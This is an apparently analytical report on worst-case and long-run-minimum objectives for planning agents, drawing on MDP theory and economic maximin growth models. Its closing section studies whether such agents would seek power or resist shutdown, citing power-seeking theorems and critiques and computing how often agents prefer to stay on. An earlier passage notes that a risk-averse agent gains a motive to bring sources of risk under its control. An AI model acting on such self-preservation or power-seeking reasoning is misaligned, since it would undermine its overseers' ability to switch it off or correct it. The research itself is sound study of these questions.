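To maximise the probability of never falling below c, the planner uses a different recursion. States that score below c get the value 0, and every other state gets the average value of the next state under the best action. The planner again has to iterate downward, starting from 1 for states that score at least c, because any probability satisfies the recursion in a loop of safe states.

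In a finite world, a policy without memory is enough for both of these targets, as it is for the minimum when nothing is random. The expected minimum can require memory, because the best action can depend on the *running minimum*, the lowest score so far, as well as the current state.

### The long-run minimum

The long-run minimum depends only on where the agent ends up, so the planner can solve the problem in two stages. It first finds the sets of states in which the agent can stay forever and values each by its lowest recurring score. It then steers the agent towards the best set the agent can reach. In the original six-state world without chance, the sets are B alone (value 5), C with D (3) and G alone (9). The agent goes to G, and the 4 on the way there does not affect the long-run minimum.

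In a finite Markov decision process, an *end component* is a set of states where the agent can choose actions that never take it outside the set and still get from any state in the set to any other. Chatterjee and Henzinger use the fact that, under any policy, the states the agent visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. The long-run minimum of almost every stream is therefore the lowest score in some end component.

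One end component can contain another. If C had an extra action that stayed at C, the agent could remain there and collect 8s, even though the larger set of C and D contains a 3. Checking every set separately could take too long in a large world, so Chatterjee and Henzinger's algorithm goes through the scores from highest to lowest. For each score v, it finds the states from which the agent can ensure with probability 1 that, from some point on, every score is at least v. It assigns these states the value v and removes them. It also removes any state where chance might lead into the removed set or where the agent can only move into it. Then it repeats the search at the next score.

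In the version where A leads to G with probability p < 1 and otherwise to D, only G qualifies at score 9. The algorithm removes both G and A, because A might lead to G. At score 5, B and Start qualify, since the agent can go from Start to B. At score 3, C and D qualify.

For the steering stage, Chatterjee and Henzinger give every state with an assigned value an extra action that stops the process and yields that value. The planner needs the policy with the highest expected value, which it can find by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Stopping at Start yields 5. Going to A has an expected value of 9p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 6p, which exceeds 5 when p is greater than one third. With p = 1/2, the agent accepts an even chance of being stuck with recurring 3s, for an expected value of 6. An agent that maximises the probability of a long-run minimum of at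 least 5 goes to B instead.

Both stages run in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Chatterjee and Henzinger also show that, in a finite Markov decision process, some policy without memory or randomness achieves the highest expected long-run minimum from every state. Mayr and Munday explain that the agent doesn't need to keep count, because it only has to ensure that it visits certain states or makes certain moves finitely often. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) notes that the long-run average is equally tractable in finite worlds. With infinitely many states, an optimal policy may not exist.

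## When do these objectives fail to pick out a plan?

Both worst-state objectives always have at least one best plan in a finite world, but they may have none in a world with infinitely many states. Even when a best plan exists, an agent that checks only its next step can miss it, and a small constant risk can make all plans equally bad. The small worlds below and the figures calculated from them are this report's own illustrations, except where a source is named.

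### When a later stop is always better

Suppose an agent receives 0.5 at every step while it waits. If it stops after n waits, it receives 1 − 1/(n + 2) at every step from then on. Stopping at once gives 0.5 forever, stopping after eight waits gives 0.9, and after 98 waits, 0.99. This world has infinitely many states because the state has to record how long the agent has waited. Models of economic growth can have the same structure if one more period of saving always allows higher consumption later.

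Under the long-run minimum, stopping after n waits is worth 1 − 1/(n + 2). This value rises toward 1 but never reaches it, so every plan that stops is worse than the plan that stops one step later. Waiting forever is worth only 0.5, the same as stopping at once and less than any other plan, so no plan is best. The long-run average gives the same values, so it has no best plan either. The discounted average does have a best plan, because it gives less weight to what happens after a longer wait. With γ = 0.9, stopping after three waits and stopping after four tie for best, at about 0.72.

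Under the minimum objective, every plan is worth 0.5, because the lowest value in every stream is 0.5. All plans therefore tie for best, and the agent has no reason to prefer stopping at 0.99 to waiting forever.

The minimum usually has a best plan for a more general reason. A list of plans approaches a final plan if each plan on the list matches the final one for longer than the plan before it. For example, the plans that stop after one wait, two waits, three waits and so on approach waiting forever. If every plan on such a list keeps the score at or above c, so does the final plan, because each of its steps also occurs in some plan on the list. The minimum can therefore jump up in the limit but not down, a property called *upper semicontinuity*. The long-run minimum lacks this property. Each stopping plan eventually reaches its high scores, but later plans take longer to get there, and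 waiting forever never does. The long-run minimum therefore climbs towards 1 along the list but is 0.5 for waiting forever.

Upper semicontinuity guarantees a best plan if each state has only finitely many possible next states. In any infinite sequence of plans whose minimums approach the highest attainable level, infinitely many plans share a first move, infinitely many of those share a second, and so on. These shared moves form a plan that reaches the highest level. The argument fails if a state can have infinitely many next states. For example, if the agent starts in a state with score 1 and can go directly to any of infinitely many others, where the nth gives 1 − 1/(n + 2) forever, the minimum objective has no best plan either. Mayr and Munday use the corresponding result for worlds with chance, which is that if every state has finitely many next states, some policy achieves the highest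 possible probability of never leaving a safe set.

An agent whose objective is the long-run minimum can avoid the problem by aiming for a fixed level. If its target is at least 0.99, any plan that stops after 98 or more waits is good enough. Mayr and Munday give a world with the same contrast, where every policy is optimal for keeping the long-run minimum at or above 0 but no policy maximises the minimum's expected value.

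### How much a good policy has to remember

Where no best policy exists, an agent can still look for one whose value is within a small margin of the highest value that policies can approach but not reach. Mayr and Munday work out how much memory such policies need in worlds with *countably* many states, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. They mainly study the goal of maximizing the probability that the long-run minimum is at least 0.

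If every state has finitely many possible next states, the agent can get arbitrarily close to the highest probability without memory, using a policy that looks only at the current state. If some states have infinitely many next states, the agent may need a *step counter*, a clock that shows how many steps have passed. A step counter is always enough, even in worlds where no finite memory is. If a best policy exists, some policy of the same kind is also best. This holds both for this target and for the expected long-run minimum.

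A repeated gamble shows how an agent can do better with a clock that counts rounds. In each round, the agent names a whole number i, and the next score is −1 with probability 2⁻ⁱ and 0 otherwise. If the agent names 1, 2, 3, … in successive rounds, the expected number of −1s over the endless future is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. With probability 1, the −1s therefore eventually stop, and the long-run minimum is 0. An agent with finite memory has only finitely many memory settings, each with a fixed risk of −1. Even the smallest of these risks, repeated forever, makes −1 recur forever with probability 1. Mayr and Munday report the same contrast for a world they construct, where every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0 but some policy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1.

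The agent can't lower its risk in this way when each state has finitely many next states. Mayr and Munday prove that if no policy can be sure of avoiding a set of bad moves from some state, then every policy has at least a fixed positive chance of making one within a certain number of steps. A run that keeps returning to that state faces this chance again and again, so it fails with probability 1. Successful runs either enter a region where the agent can avoid bad moves for good or keep moving on to new states. In the second case, the agent can tell from the state how far it has come, so it doesn't need a clock.

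### When no single delay does any harm

An agent can also fail in a world with only two states. It starts in state W, where it scores 0, and can either wait there or move to state G, where it scores 1 forever. The highest long-run minimum it can attain is 1. This remains true after any finite number of waits, because the agent can still move, so each wait is optimal. But an agent that always waits scores 0 forever.

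This world has many best plans, such as moving at once or after a million steps. The problem comes from testing a plan one step at a time. Mayr and Munday rely on an older result from gambling theory that gives two conditions for a policy to maximise the expected long-run minimum. No move may lower the attainable value, and the scores the agent receives must catch up with that value in the long run. Waiting forever meets the first condition but not the second, because the attainable value stays at 1 while the score stays at 0. A planner that has computed every state's value correctly must therefore still check that its policy achieves those values.

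The minimum objective does not need the second condition, because an agent that never lets the attainable minimum fall never gets a score below it. Discounting avoids endless delay because each wait reduces the plan's value. With γ = 0.9, moving at once is worth 0.9 and moving one step later is worth 0.81.

Researchers who study reasoning in AI systems call a similar problem the *procrastination paradox*. One agent in an endless series has to press a button, and each agent presses it only if it is not certain that a later agent will. The AI Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* analyses a version in which the agents use an idealised device to predict one another's choices. Suppose the device gave a probability below 1 that agent i or a later agent presses the button. The probability that an agent after i presses it would then also be below 1, so agent i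 would press it, which contradicts the first probability. Every agent must therefore be certain that someone will press the button. But this reasoning doesn't require any particular agent to press it, and the predictions remain consistent even if no agent ever does.

In *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky describes a related theorem in logic by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an endless series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then none of the theories can be true of the ordinary whole numbers. As in state W, each step relies on a later one, without end. But the agent in W need not believe anything false, because a long-run minimum of 1 does remain attainable. Its mistake is to assume that it will reach an outcome merely because it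 still can.

Delay can also look better than acting, as in the world where stopping later always gives a higher reward. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives an example based on the St. Petersburg game, in which every prize is finite but the expected prize is infinite. After each game, the agent can give up its winnings and pay a fee to play again. A naive maximiser of expected value always plays again, so it loses money in every round forever.

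### Ways to end the delay

One remedy is for the agent to choose a whole plan instead of a single step. It picks a plan whose value is within some margin of the highest attainable value and carries it out without reconsidering. In W, any plan worth at least 0.99 has to move at some point. In the world with better and better stops, a margin of 0.01 leads the agent to stop after 98 waits or more. But the margin is arbitrary, and the agent has to keep to its plan even though a later stop would be better.

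*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* suggests a different remedy, which it illustrates with washing the dishes. The agent assumes that if it doesn't act now, it never will. In W, the agent then compares 1 for moving with 0 for never moving, so it moves. But this assumption can make an agent act too soon. In the world with better stops, after waiting once, the agent compares two thirds for stopping with 0.5 for never stopping. It stops, although waiting longer could have brought it close to 1.

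Tossing a coin whenever two moves tie also gets the agent out of W with probability 1, but only because the agent can't return from G to W. If it could, returning would tie with staying, so the agent would keep going back to W and its long-run minimum would be 0.

Internet forum discussions of the paradox have also suggested a *continuous* utility function, which gives nearly equal values to any two streams that agree for long enough at the start. The discounted sum is continuous if scores are bounded. With a continuous utility function, if waiting one more step never lowers utility, waiting forever doesn't either, because plans that move later and later approach the plan that never moves. A best plan also always exists if each state has finitely many next states.

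The long-run minimum cannot be made continuous without giving up prefix-independence. Suppose we have any two streams x and y, and we replace the first n scores of y with those of x. Under prefix-independence, the new stream has the same value as y, however large n is. But as n grows, the new stream agrees with x for longer, so under a continuous rule its value must approach x's. A rule with both properties must therefore give x and y the same value, which means it rates all streams the same.

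Continuity is also debatable because it implies that, for some large t, a flourishing civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts forever. People who care about the long run may reject this, but then they lose the general guarantee that a best plan exists.

### When every step carries some risk

Suppose an agent scores 1 at every step until it falls permanently into the worst state, which scores 0. If it falls with probability h at each step, its chance of surviving n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 however small h is. When h is one in a million, half of all runs have fallen by about 693,000 steps, or eight days at one step per second, and about one in 22,000 survives ten million steps. Over an endless future, the agent falls with probability 1, so the expected minimum and the expected long-run minimum are both 0.

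Even a temporary fall lowers the minimum permanently. If the agent returns to the good state after each fall and faces the same risk again, it falls infinitely often with probability 1, so the long-run minimum is also 0.

Under these objectives, a policy that cuts the risk of falling from one in ten per step to one in a million gains nothing. If falls are permanent, the discounted average with γ = 0.99 gives the riskier policy about 0.09 and the safer one about 0.9999. Changing how a worst-state objective handles chance does not help, because the probability of never falling and the worst possible outcome are both 0 for every policy.

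The agent escapes this collapse only if the risk shrinks fast enough. Let hₜ be the chance of a fall at step t if the agent has survived so far, and suppose it is always less than 1. The chance of never falling is positive exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. If the sum is finite, the risks after some step add up to less than 1, so the agent has a positive chance of surviving all of them. If it is infinite, the chance of surviving n steps shrinks to 0 as n grows, because 1 − h is never more than e⁻ʰ and so that chance is at most e to the power −(h₁ + … + hₙ).

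| Chance of a fall at successive steps | Sum of the risks | Chance of never falling | Half of all runs have fallen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 every time | infinite | 0 | 693,000 steps |
| 0.01, 0.005, 0.0033, … (0.01/t) | infinite | 0 | about 7 × 10²⁹ steps |
| 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025, … (halving) | 0.02 | about 98% | never |
| 0.05 once, then 0 | 0.05 | 95% | never |

In the second row, the risk shrinks toward zero, but too slowly to prevent eventual failure. No machine will ever run for 7 × 10²⁹ steps, yet both worst-state objectives give this plan the same value as one that usually fails within ten steps.

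*Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar problem for agents that have to visit good states infinitely often. In one example, the agent repeatedly picks from options numbered 1, 2, 3, …, where option i leads to a good state with probability 2⁻ⁱ and to permanent failure with probability 3⁻ⁱ. Every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0, because it keeps repeating some fixed risk. Using each option once also succeeds with probability 0, because the chances of reaching a good state shrink too quickly. But the agent succeeds with probability of about 11 per cent if it uses option 1 twice, option 2 four times, option 3 eight times and so on. An agent with a worst-state objective that only has to avoid falling doesn't need to keep reaching good states, so it can reduce its risks as fast as the world allows.

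In a finite world, the risk per step cannot keep shrinking forever without reaching 0. Either the agent can reach a region where it can avoid the worst state for certain, or every policy enters the worst state with probability 1. Where such a region exists, the agent prefers any plan with some chance of reaching it to any plan with none. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of permanent safety and a 99 per cent chance of entering the worst state immediately has an expected minimum of 0.01. Staying put at a constant risk of one in a million per step has an expected minimum of 0, because the agent eventually enters the worst state with probability 1. Such an agent therefore has a motive to bring sources of risk under its control.

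### Finite horizons and limits on risk

An obvious reply is that no machine runs forever, and over a finite horizon the minimum objective can distinguish a smaller risk from a larger one. Over 100,000 steps, a risk of one in a million per step leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival, while a risk of one in 100,000 leaves 37 per cent.

But the ranking can depend on the length of the horizon. A plan that takes a single 5 per cent risk and is safe from then on beats a plan with a one-in-a-million risk at each step only if the horizon is longer than about 51,000 steps. The objective also doesn't count anything after the horizon, so the agent has no reason to avoid ending in a state where a fall is certain one step later.

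A finite horizon doesn't work for the long-run minimum, because that objective is prefix-independent. A designer could replace the objective with the lowest score in a later window, such as steps 1,000 to 2,000. The agent in W then has to move before the window opens. But if the agent replans at every step and the window moves forward each time, waiting one more step is harmless again, and the agent can delay forever.

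Another reply is to set a limit on the probability of a fall within a given number of steps and let the agent maximise something else within that limit. A risk of one in a million per step stays within a 1 per cent limit for about 10,000 steps. The designer has to choose both the limit and the number of steps, and the agent has no reason to reduce the risk further once it is within the limit.

The agent could also maximise the expected number of steps before the first fall. This needs no horizon and ranks a per-step risk of one in a million (a million steps) above one in 100,000 (100,000 steps). But it adds up good steps over time, so it is not a worst-state objective. It also can't distinguish between plans that might reach permanent safety, because the expected number of steps is infinite whether the chance of reaching it is 1 per cent or 95 per cent.

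## What does the planner do when it starts poor or has already suffered a loss?

If a planner with the minimum objective starts poor, it usually stays poor, even when one lean year would make every later year better. Economists noticed this in the early 1970s, when they applied Rawls's maximin to saving, treating each generation as one time step. The first generation is the worst off because no ancestor left it anything, so maximin selects the plan that is best for that generation, under which it saves nothing. Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, recount that Rawls and the economist Robert Solow both found this result peculiar. Rawls refused to apply the principle between generations for this reason.

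HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains the result by comparing the maximin planner with one that adds up utilities. When one generation saves, the second planner counts both the utility lost now and the larger gain later. The maximin planner counts only the loss, because the gain goes to generations that are already better off. If the population grows, each generation invests just enough to equip the additional people as well as the existing ones.

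### A stock of 100

Suppose a planner owns a stock of 100 that yields 10 per cent a year, and its score each year is the amount it consumes. The most it can consume every year forever is 10, which keeps the stock at 100. If it consumes 10.1 a year, the stock shrinks slowly at first and then faster, and in the 49th year too little remains to supply 10.1.

The planner could also consume 9 in the first year. The stock would then grow to 101 and yield 10.1 in every later year. Ten of those years would recover the unit it gave up, and the rest would be a net gain. A discounting planner accepts this trade if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Under the minimum objective, the trade is worth 9 and consuming 10 every year is worth 10, so the planner refuses, however much the later years would yield.

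*A tale of two Rawlsian criteria* (Ha-Huy, 2019) gives the general result for a renewable resource. It depends on the *golden rule* stock, the level that allows the highest constant consumption. A planner that starts below this level has exactly one best plan, which is to keep its stock constant, while one that starts above it has infinitely many, all of which run the stock down towards the golden rule. If extra stock never stops being productive, as in the example above, there is no such level and the planner keeps its stock constant wherever it starts.

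*Growth and Long-Run Sustainability* (Cairns and Martinet, 2019) uses a model of a fishery in which a fish stock S grows by S(1 − S) per unit of time, where S = 1 is the most the water can support. Growth peaks at 1/4 when the stock is 1/2, which is called the golden rule stock. From an overfished stock of 0.2, the maximin plan harvests 0.16 forever. A complete fishing ban would bring the stock to 1/2 in about 1.4 units of time, roughly as long as a very small stock takes to quadruple, and the fleet could then harvest 0.25 forever. The maximin plan doesn't do this because the harvest would be 0 during the ban.

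How much the planner gives up depends on its starting stock. With a stock of 10 instead of 100, it consumes 1 a year forever. If it consumed 0.9 a year for 26 years, it could then consume about 2.1 a year forever, but it rejects this plan because consumption in the worst years would be 0.9 instead of 1. Cairns and Martinet (2013), in *An Environmental-Economic Measure of Sustainable Development*, report the common criticism that maximin can hold a poor economy in a "poverty trap".

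### What the planner preserves

With several stocks, preserving the worst score does not always mean preserving each stock. Solow's 1974 model has manufactured capital and a resource such as oil that the economy needs but cannot renew. The resource has to shrink, so the economy can hold consumption constant only by building up capital to offset the depletion. This is the investment rule that John Hartwick published in 1977. Cairns and Martinet write it in terms of the maximin value, the highest utility that the economy can sustain. If μᵢ is the amount by which one more unit of stock i raises the maximin value, then along the maximin path

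μ₁ × (change in stock 1) + μ₂ × (change in stock 2) + … = 0.

Net investment is zero, although individual stocks may rise or fall.

Even when every stock can renew itself, the planner may do better by running one down than by keeping them all constant. If the example also had a second stock of 100 that yields only 5 per cent, and the planner could consume the output of either, keeping both constant would give 15 a year. The planner could instead take 18 a year from the second stock, which would last between six and seven years. By then the first stock would have grown to about 189, enough to supply 18.9 a year forever. Cairns, del Campo and Martinet (2019), in *Sustainability of an economy relying on two reproducible assets*, show that such a gain is possible whenever two goods can substitute for each other and one stock is more productive at the margin. There is less to gain if people need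 the two goods in fixed proportions. In the 2017 version, Cairns and colleagues find that extra units of the more abundant stock then add nothing to what the economy can sustain.

In Solow's model, it may be impossible to keep consumption above any positive level forever, even if both stocks start out positive (Withagen, Asheim and Buchholz, 2002). Consumption then has an infimum of 0 under every plan, so the minimum objective ranks a plan that lasts for centuries and one that uses everything up at once equally.

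### How growth becomes possible

Cairns and Martinet prove that no decision can put present utility above the maximin value and also raise that value. If one could, the economy would enjoy more than the maximin value now and could sustain more than that afterwards, which contradicts the definition of the maximin value. Raising the maximin value therefore normally requires present utility below it. The economy also has to invest what it saves. For example, a planner with a stock of 100 that consumes 9 of the 10 units it produces and throws away the tenth still has a stock of 100.

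In the stock example, the maximin value is a tenth of the stock, so each unit of saving raises it by 0.1. How long consumption can grow depends on the size of the initial sacrifice. If consumption starts at 9 and rises by 2 per cent a year, it reaches the maximin value in the ninth year, at about 10.5, and has to stop rising. If it starts at 8 and rises at the same rate, it never reaches the maximin value, because the stock also grows by 2 per cent a year.

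Cairns and Martinet study economies that follow rules of thumb like these and switch to the maximin plan only when utility catches up with the maximin value. The maximin value limits growth in these economies but is not their objective. A planner that maximises its minimum utility would never choose such a path, because utility at the first step is lower than the level the planner could sustain.

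Two changes to the objective do make a poor planner save. One is to discount each year's score before taking the minimum. HET Website points out that this makes later years matter more, the opposite of discounting's usual effect, because shrinking their scores makes them the lowest. If the planner in the stock example maximises the lowest value of 0.95ᵗ times its consumption in year t, it consumes 4.74 in the first year and about 5.3 per cent more each year after that. This works only if the discount factor doesn't require consumption to grow faster than the stock can. At 0.9, consumption would have to grow by 11 per cent a year, which is too fast, so every plan is worth 0.

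The other is to take the worst case over discount factors instead of over years. Ha-Huy considers a planner that judges each stream by its lowest discounted average across all discount factors between 0 and 1. This planner also stands still when it starts below the golden rule, because a factor near 0 puts almost all the weight on the first year. But Ha-Huy also reports a result by Drugeon and colleagues for ranges that exclude factors near 0. With such a range, a sufficiently poor planner saves just as an ordinary discounting planner with the lowest permitted factor would. In the stock example, a planner whose factors all lie above 10/11 accepts 9 now for 10.1 later.

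### Endless saving under the long-run minimum

The long-run minimum produces the opposite behaviour. Suppose the planner saves its whole income for n years and then lives on the yield. It can consume 25.9 a year forever after ten years of saving, and about 1,174 after fifty. Saving for another year always raises the permanent level by 10 per cent and gives up only one year's consumption, which doesn't affect the long-run minimum. So no plan of this form is best, and a planner that keeps putting off the switch consumes nothing and has a long-run minimum of 0.

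This is the delay problem from the world where stopping later is always better, except that here the rewards have no upper limit. The planner can avoid the problem by letting consumption grow while it saves. If consumption starts at 8 and rises by 2 per cent a year, it eventually stays above any given level, so the long-run minimum is infinite. But the long-run minimum is also infinite if consumption starts at 0.01 and grows by 0.1 per cent a year, so the planner has no reason under this objective to prefer the first plan. In the fishery, where growth has a peak, best plans exist. The planner lets the stock recover to 1/2 and harvests 0.25 from then on, but it has no reason to hurry the recovery.

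Chichilnisky's criterion, which adds a term for the long run to a discounted sum, does not remove the problem. Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource conservation across generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky model*, report that the criterion has no best plan in the standard growth model. The discounted part favours consuming now and building up the stock later. Postponing the build-up lowers the discounted value of the consumption given up for it and leaves the long-run term unchanged, so a later date is always better.

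### After a loss

Suppose the planner with a stock of 100 has an accident and consumes only 4 one year, but its stock remains intact. What it does next depends on whether the minimum covers its whole history or only the years ahead.

The accident did no lasting damage, but if the planner counts its whole history, no plan can now be worth more than 4. It had a single best plan before the accident, but now all plans that stay at 4 or above tie, so it has no reason to do better than 4. It may return to 10, but it may equally consume 4 a year and throw away the other 6. It could even destroy 60 units of the stock at once, since the remaining 40 yield 4 a year. (In the threshold method's terms, every stock of 40 or more is in the viability kernel for level 4.)

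If the planner looks only forward, it ignores the accident and returns to 10. Cairns and Martinet use this convention, defining the minimum over the present and all later times. The accident also doesn't affect the long-run minimum, because that minimum is prefix-independent.

When there is no randomness, the two conventions never recommend conflicting plans. If the lowest score so far is m, the whole-history planner maximises the smaller of m and the lowest future score. Any plan that maximises the lowest future score also maximises this quantity, so looking forward only breaks ties that the whole-history planner would leave open. The conventions also agree when the loss is in the stock itself. If a planner has always consumed 10 and then loses half its stock, it can sustain only 5, and consuming 5 is optimal under both conventions.

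When outcomes are uncertain, this difference can become a conflict. Suppose a planner that maximises the expected minimum can stake its stock of 100 on a venture that is equally likely to leave it with 240 or 30, which would give it 24 or 3 a year forever.

| Lowest past score that the planner counts | Value of keeping the stock | Value of the venture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (looks only forward) | 10 | 13.5 | Venture |
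| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | Keep |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | Keep |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Either |

All four planners have the same stock and the same options. A planner that counts its history values the good outcome at no more than its worst state so far, but the bad outcome still counts in full if it falls below that state. It therefore turns down gambles that could set a new low, even when the possible gain is enormous. Once it has been through something worse than the bad outcome, it is indifferent to whether it takes the gamble.

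A different weakness of the forward-looking planner is that it can abandon its own plans. Suppose it knows at the start that its first year will score 4 and that it will be able to take the venture in the second. Since both years lie ahead, it counts the 4 and plans to refuse. A year later the 4 is in the past, so the planner ignores it and accepts. A whole-history planner would keep to the plan. In these examples, a planner that ranks plans by its whole history and breaks ties by looking forward avoids both faults. It returns to 10 after the accident and still refuses the venture.

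### Plans that later generations abandon

Economists found a similar inconsistency in models with no randomness, where each generation cares about its descendants. Rawls had suggested such ties of sentiment as a way to justify saving, and Kenneth Arrow worked out the consequences in 1973. In Suga and Udagawa's restatement of the model, each generation's utility is a weighted sum of how well it and the next few generations live. If saving is productive enough to outweigh the lower weight on descendants, consumption under the maximin plan follows a saw-tooth pattern, rising for a few generations, dropping back to its starting level and rising again.

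Suppose the stock is still 100, and each generation cares about its own welfare and, with weight 0.95, the next generation's, where welfare is the logarithm of consumption. The best plan alternates consumption between 9.79 and 10.23. The first generation consumes a little less so that its children can have more, and the children then consume the extra instead of passing it on.

But the children care about *their* children too. When their turn comes, the stock is 100.21. If they solve the problem again, they consume 9.81 instead of 10.23 and expect the third generation to benefit. If every generation does this, consumption starts at 9.79 and grows by only 0.2 per cent a year. The first generation is then worse off by its own standard than if everyone had consumed 10, because its children never get the 10.23 it saved for.

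According to HET Website, Guillermo Calvo argued in 1978 that Arrow and Partha Dasgupta had modelled family ties wrongly. In Calvo's version, each generation cares about its children's whole utility, which includes their concern for the grandchildren, and so on. A later generation may still want to change the plan. For example, the first generation may choose to give the second and third a great deal and later ones less, while the third gives more weight to its own successors and would rather spread consumption out. But Calvo proved that in a standard growth model, every generation can be willing to follow the maximin plan.

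Later work supports this mixed answer. Leininger's *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency* (1985) finds that the best plan may or may not be time-consistent, and extends the consistent case to a wide class of models. Asheim's *Rawlsian Intergenerational Justice as a Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in a Resource Technology* (1988) studies an economy with a non-renewable resource and finds that the maximin plan is inconsistent from some starting conditions. To solve this, Asheim looks for a plan that no generation has reason to leave, given what the others will do.

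### From economies to AI planners

Arrow's saw-tooth does not arise for an AI planner with a fixed score for each state, because the planner has no descendants whose interests compete with its own. It could arise only if a designer made the present score depend on forecasts of later ones. The inconsistency in the venture example can still occur, because it requires only chance and a minimum that excludes past states.

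The stagnation result only partly applies to an agent whose scores belong to states. In the growth models, the planner chooses this year's score by choosing how much to consume, but this agent can't change the score of the state it starts in. If that score is 2, no plan has a minimum above 2, and all plans that stay at 2 or above tie. Although nothing has gone wrong, the agent is then in the same position as the planner after the accident, and it may improve its situation or leave it as it is. Cairns and Martinet describe a related exception in which the maximin value can rise without sacrifice, because no small change in the economy's decisions would increase present utility. The agent has a reason to refuse an improvement only if reaching it requires passing through a state worse than its start, as when a machine has to stop working for repairs.

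Uncertainty also changes how much a planner saves. Calvo (1977), in *Optimal Maximin Accumulation with Uncertain Future Technology*, shows that maximin leads to at least as much saving when future technology is uncertain as when it is certain. A simple case suggests how this can lead to growth. Suppose a planner has a stock of 100 that will yield either 8 or 10 per cent, and it must choose its consumption before it knows which. To get the best guaranteed minimum, it consumes 8. If the yield turns out to be 10 per cent, the stock grows to 102, and a forward-looking planner can now guarantee 8.16. Each good year raises its consumption a little, although growth was not its aim. A planner that counts its whole history has no reason to consume more, because it has already had a year at 8 and its minimum can't rise above that.

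The growth models also assume that the planner knows the yield. An agent that has to learn what its actions do must sometimes try things that might turn out badly. If it counts its whole history, a trial reduces its value only if it sets a new low, and that reduction is permanent. The agent would therefore be reluctant to experiment after a good record and much freer to do so after a bad one, whatever the experiments might teach it.

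## Would such an agent seek power or resist being switched off?

A machine that is off can't make progress on any task, so an agent with almost any goal seems to have a reason to stay on. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some means, such as survival, money and control, serve many different goals. The idea may not carry over to worst-state objectives. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the existing proofs make specific assumptions about goals, including that the agent maximises a discounted sum of scores.

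### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

The best-known proofs are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has two states beyond its entrance. On the right the agent can stay in either state, but on the left it can stay in only one and must leave the other whenever it reaches it.

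If some assignment of scores makes the left room the better choice, swapping the two rooms' scores makes the right room better, because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left. Every assignment that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, and some assignments favour the right without such a partner. In this sense, optimal policies "tend" to go right. A similar argument applies to shutdown, because an agent that shuts down stays off forever. An agent that maximises its long-run average score tends not to end up in any one particular state forever if it could stay in several others.

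Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the best value the agent can get from the next step on, averaged over possible score assignments. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, the off state has power 1/2. A state in the right room has power 2/3, which is the expected value of the higher of two random scores.

The theorems assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent observes it fully, and that its policy is exactly optimal. They also give every reshuffling of the scores equal weight. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that later theorems extend the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents with learned goals. But a move that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small world in which one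 move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is twice as likely to be optimal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the fears people base on them. An agent that avoids shutdown need not try to disempower humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that it would. Thorstad also doubts that reshuffling an agent's scores reveals much about its behaviour, since an agent maximises the scores it has. His strongest objection replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so the same theorems imply that most agents would go there. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all these states as equivalent, then counting states is not a good guide to what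 agents do.

Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that it often fails to predict behaviour, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as an open question whether today's trained frontier models represent shutdown as undesirable.

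### One off state and nine alternatives

We can test worst-state objectives in a similar world. An agent is about to leave its present state. It can go to an off state or to any of nine other states, and then stays there forever. Each of the eleven states has an independent random score from the same continuous range. The percentages in this part and the next were calculated for this report and don't come from Turner and colleagues.

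| Objective | Prefers to stay on | Indifferent | Prefers to be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Long-run minimum | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Minimum | 49% | 49% | 2% |

Under the long-run minimum, the present state doesn't count, so the agent goes to the best of the ten lasting states. With random scores, that is the off state in one case out of ten. The fraction is the same if we take any ten different scores and assign them to the states in every possible order, as Turner and colleagues do.

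Under the minimum objective, each option is worth the lower of its own score and the present score. The agent prefers to stay on only if the off state scores below both the present state and the best alternative (probability 54/110). It prefers to be off only if the off state and the present state have the two highest scores of all eleven (probability 1/55). In the remaining cases, the present state scores below both the off state and the best alternative, so the minimum is the present score whichever option the agent chooses.

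Adding alternatives makes little difference to the minimum agent. With 99 alternatives, it prefers to stay on in just under half of cases, whereas the long-run minimum agent does so in 99 per cent. A longer history makes the minimum agent prefer staying on even less often. If it has passed through ten states with independent scores, counting the present one, it prefers to stay on in only 9 per cent of cases and is indifferent in nearly all the rest.

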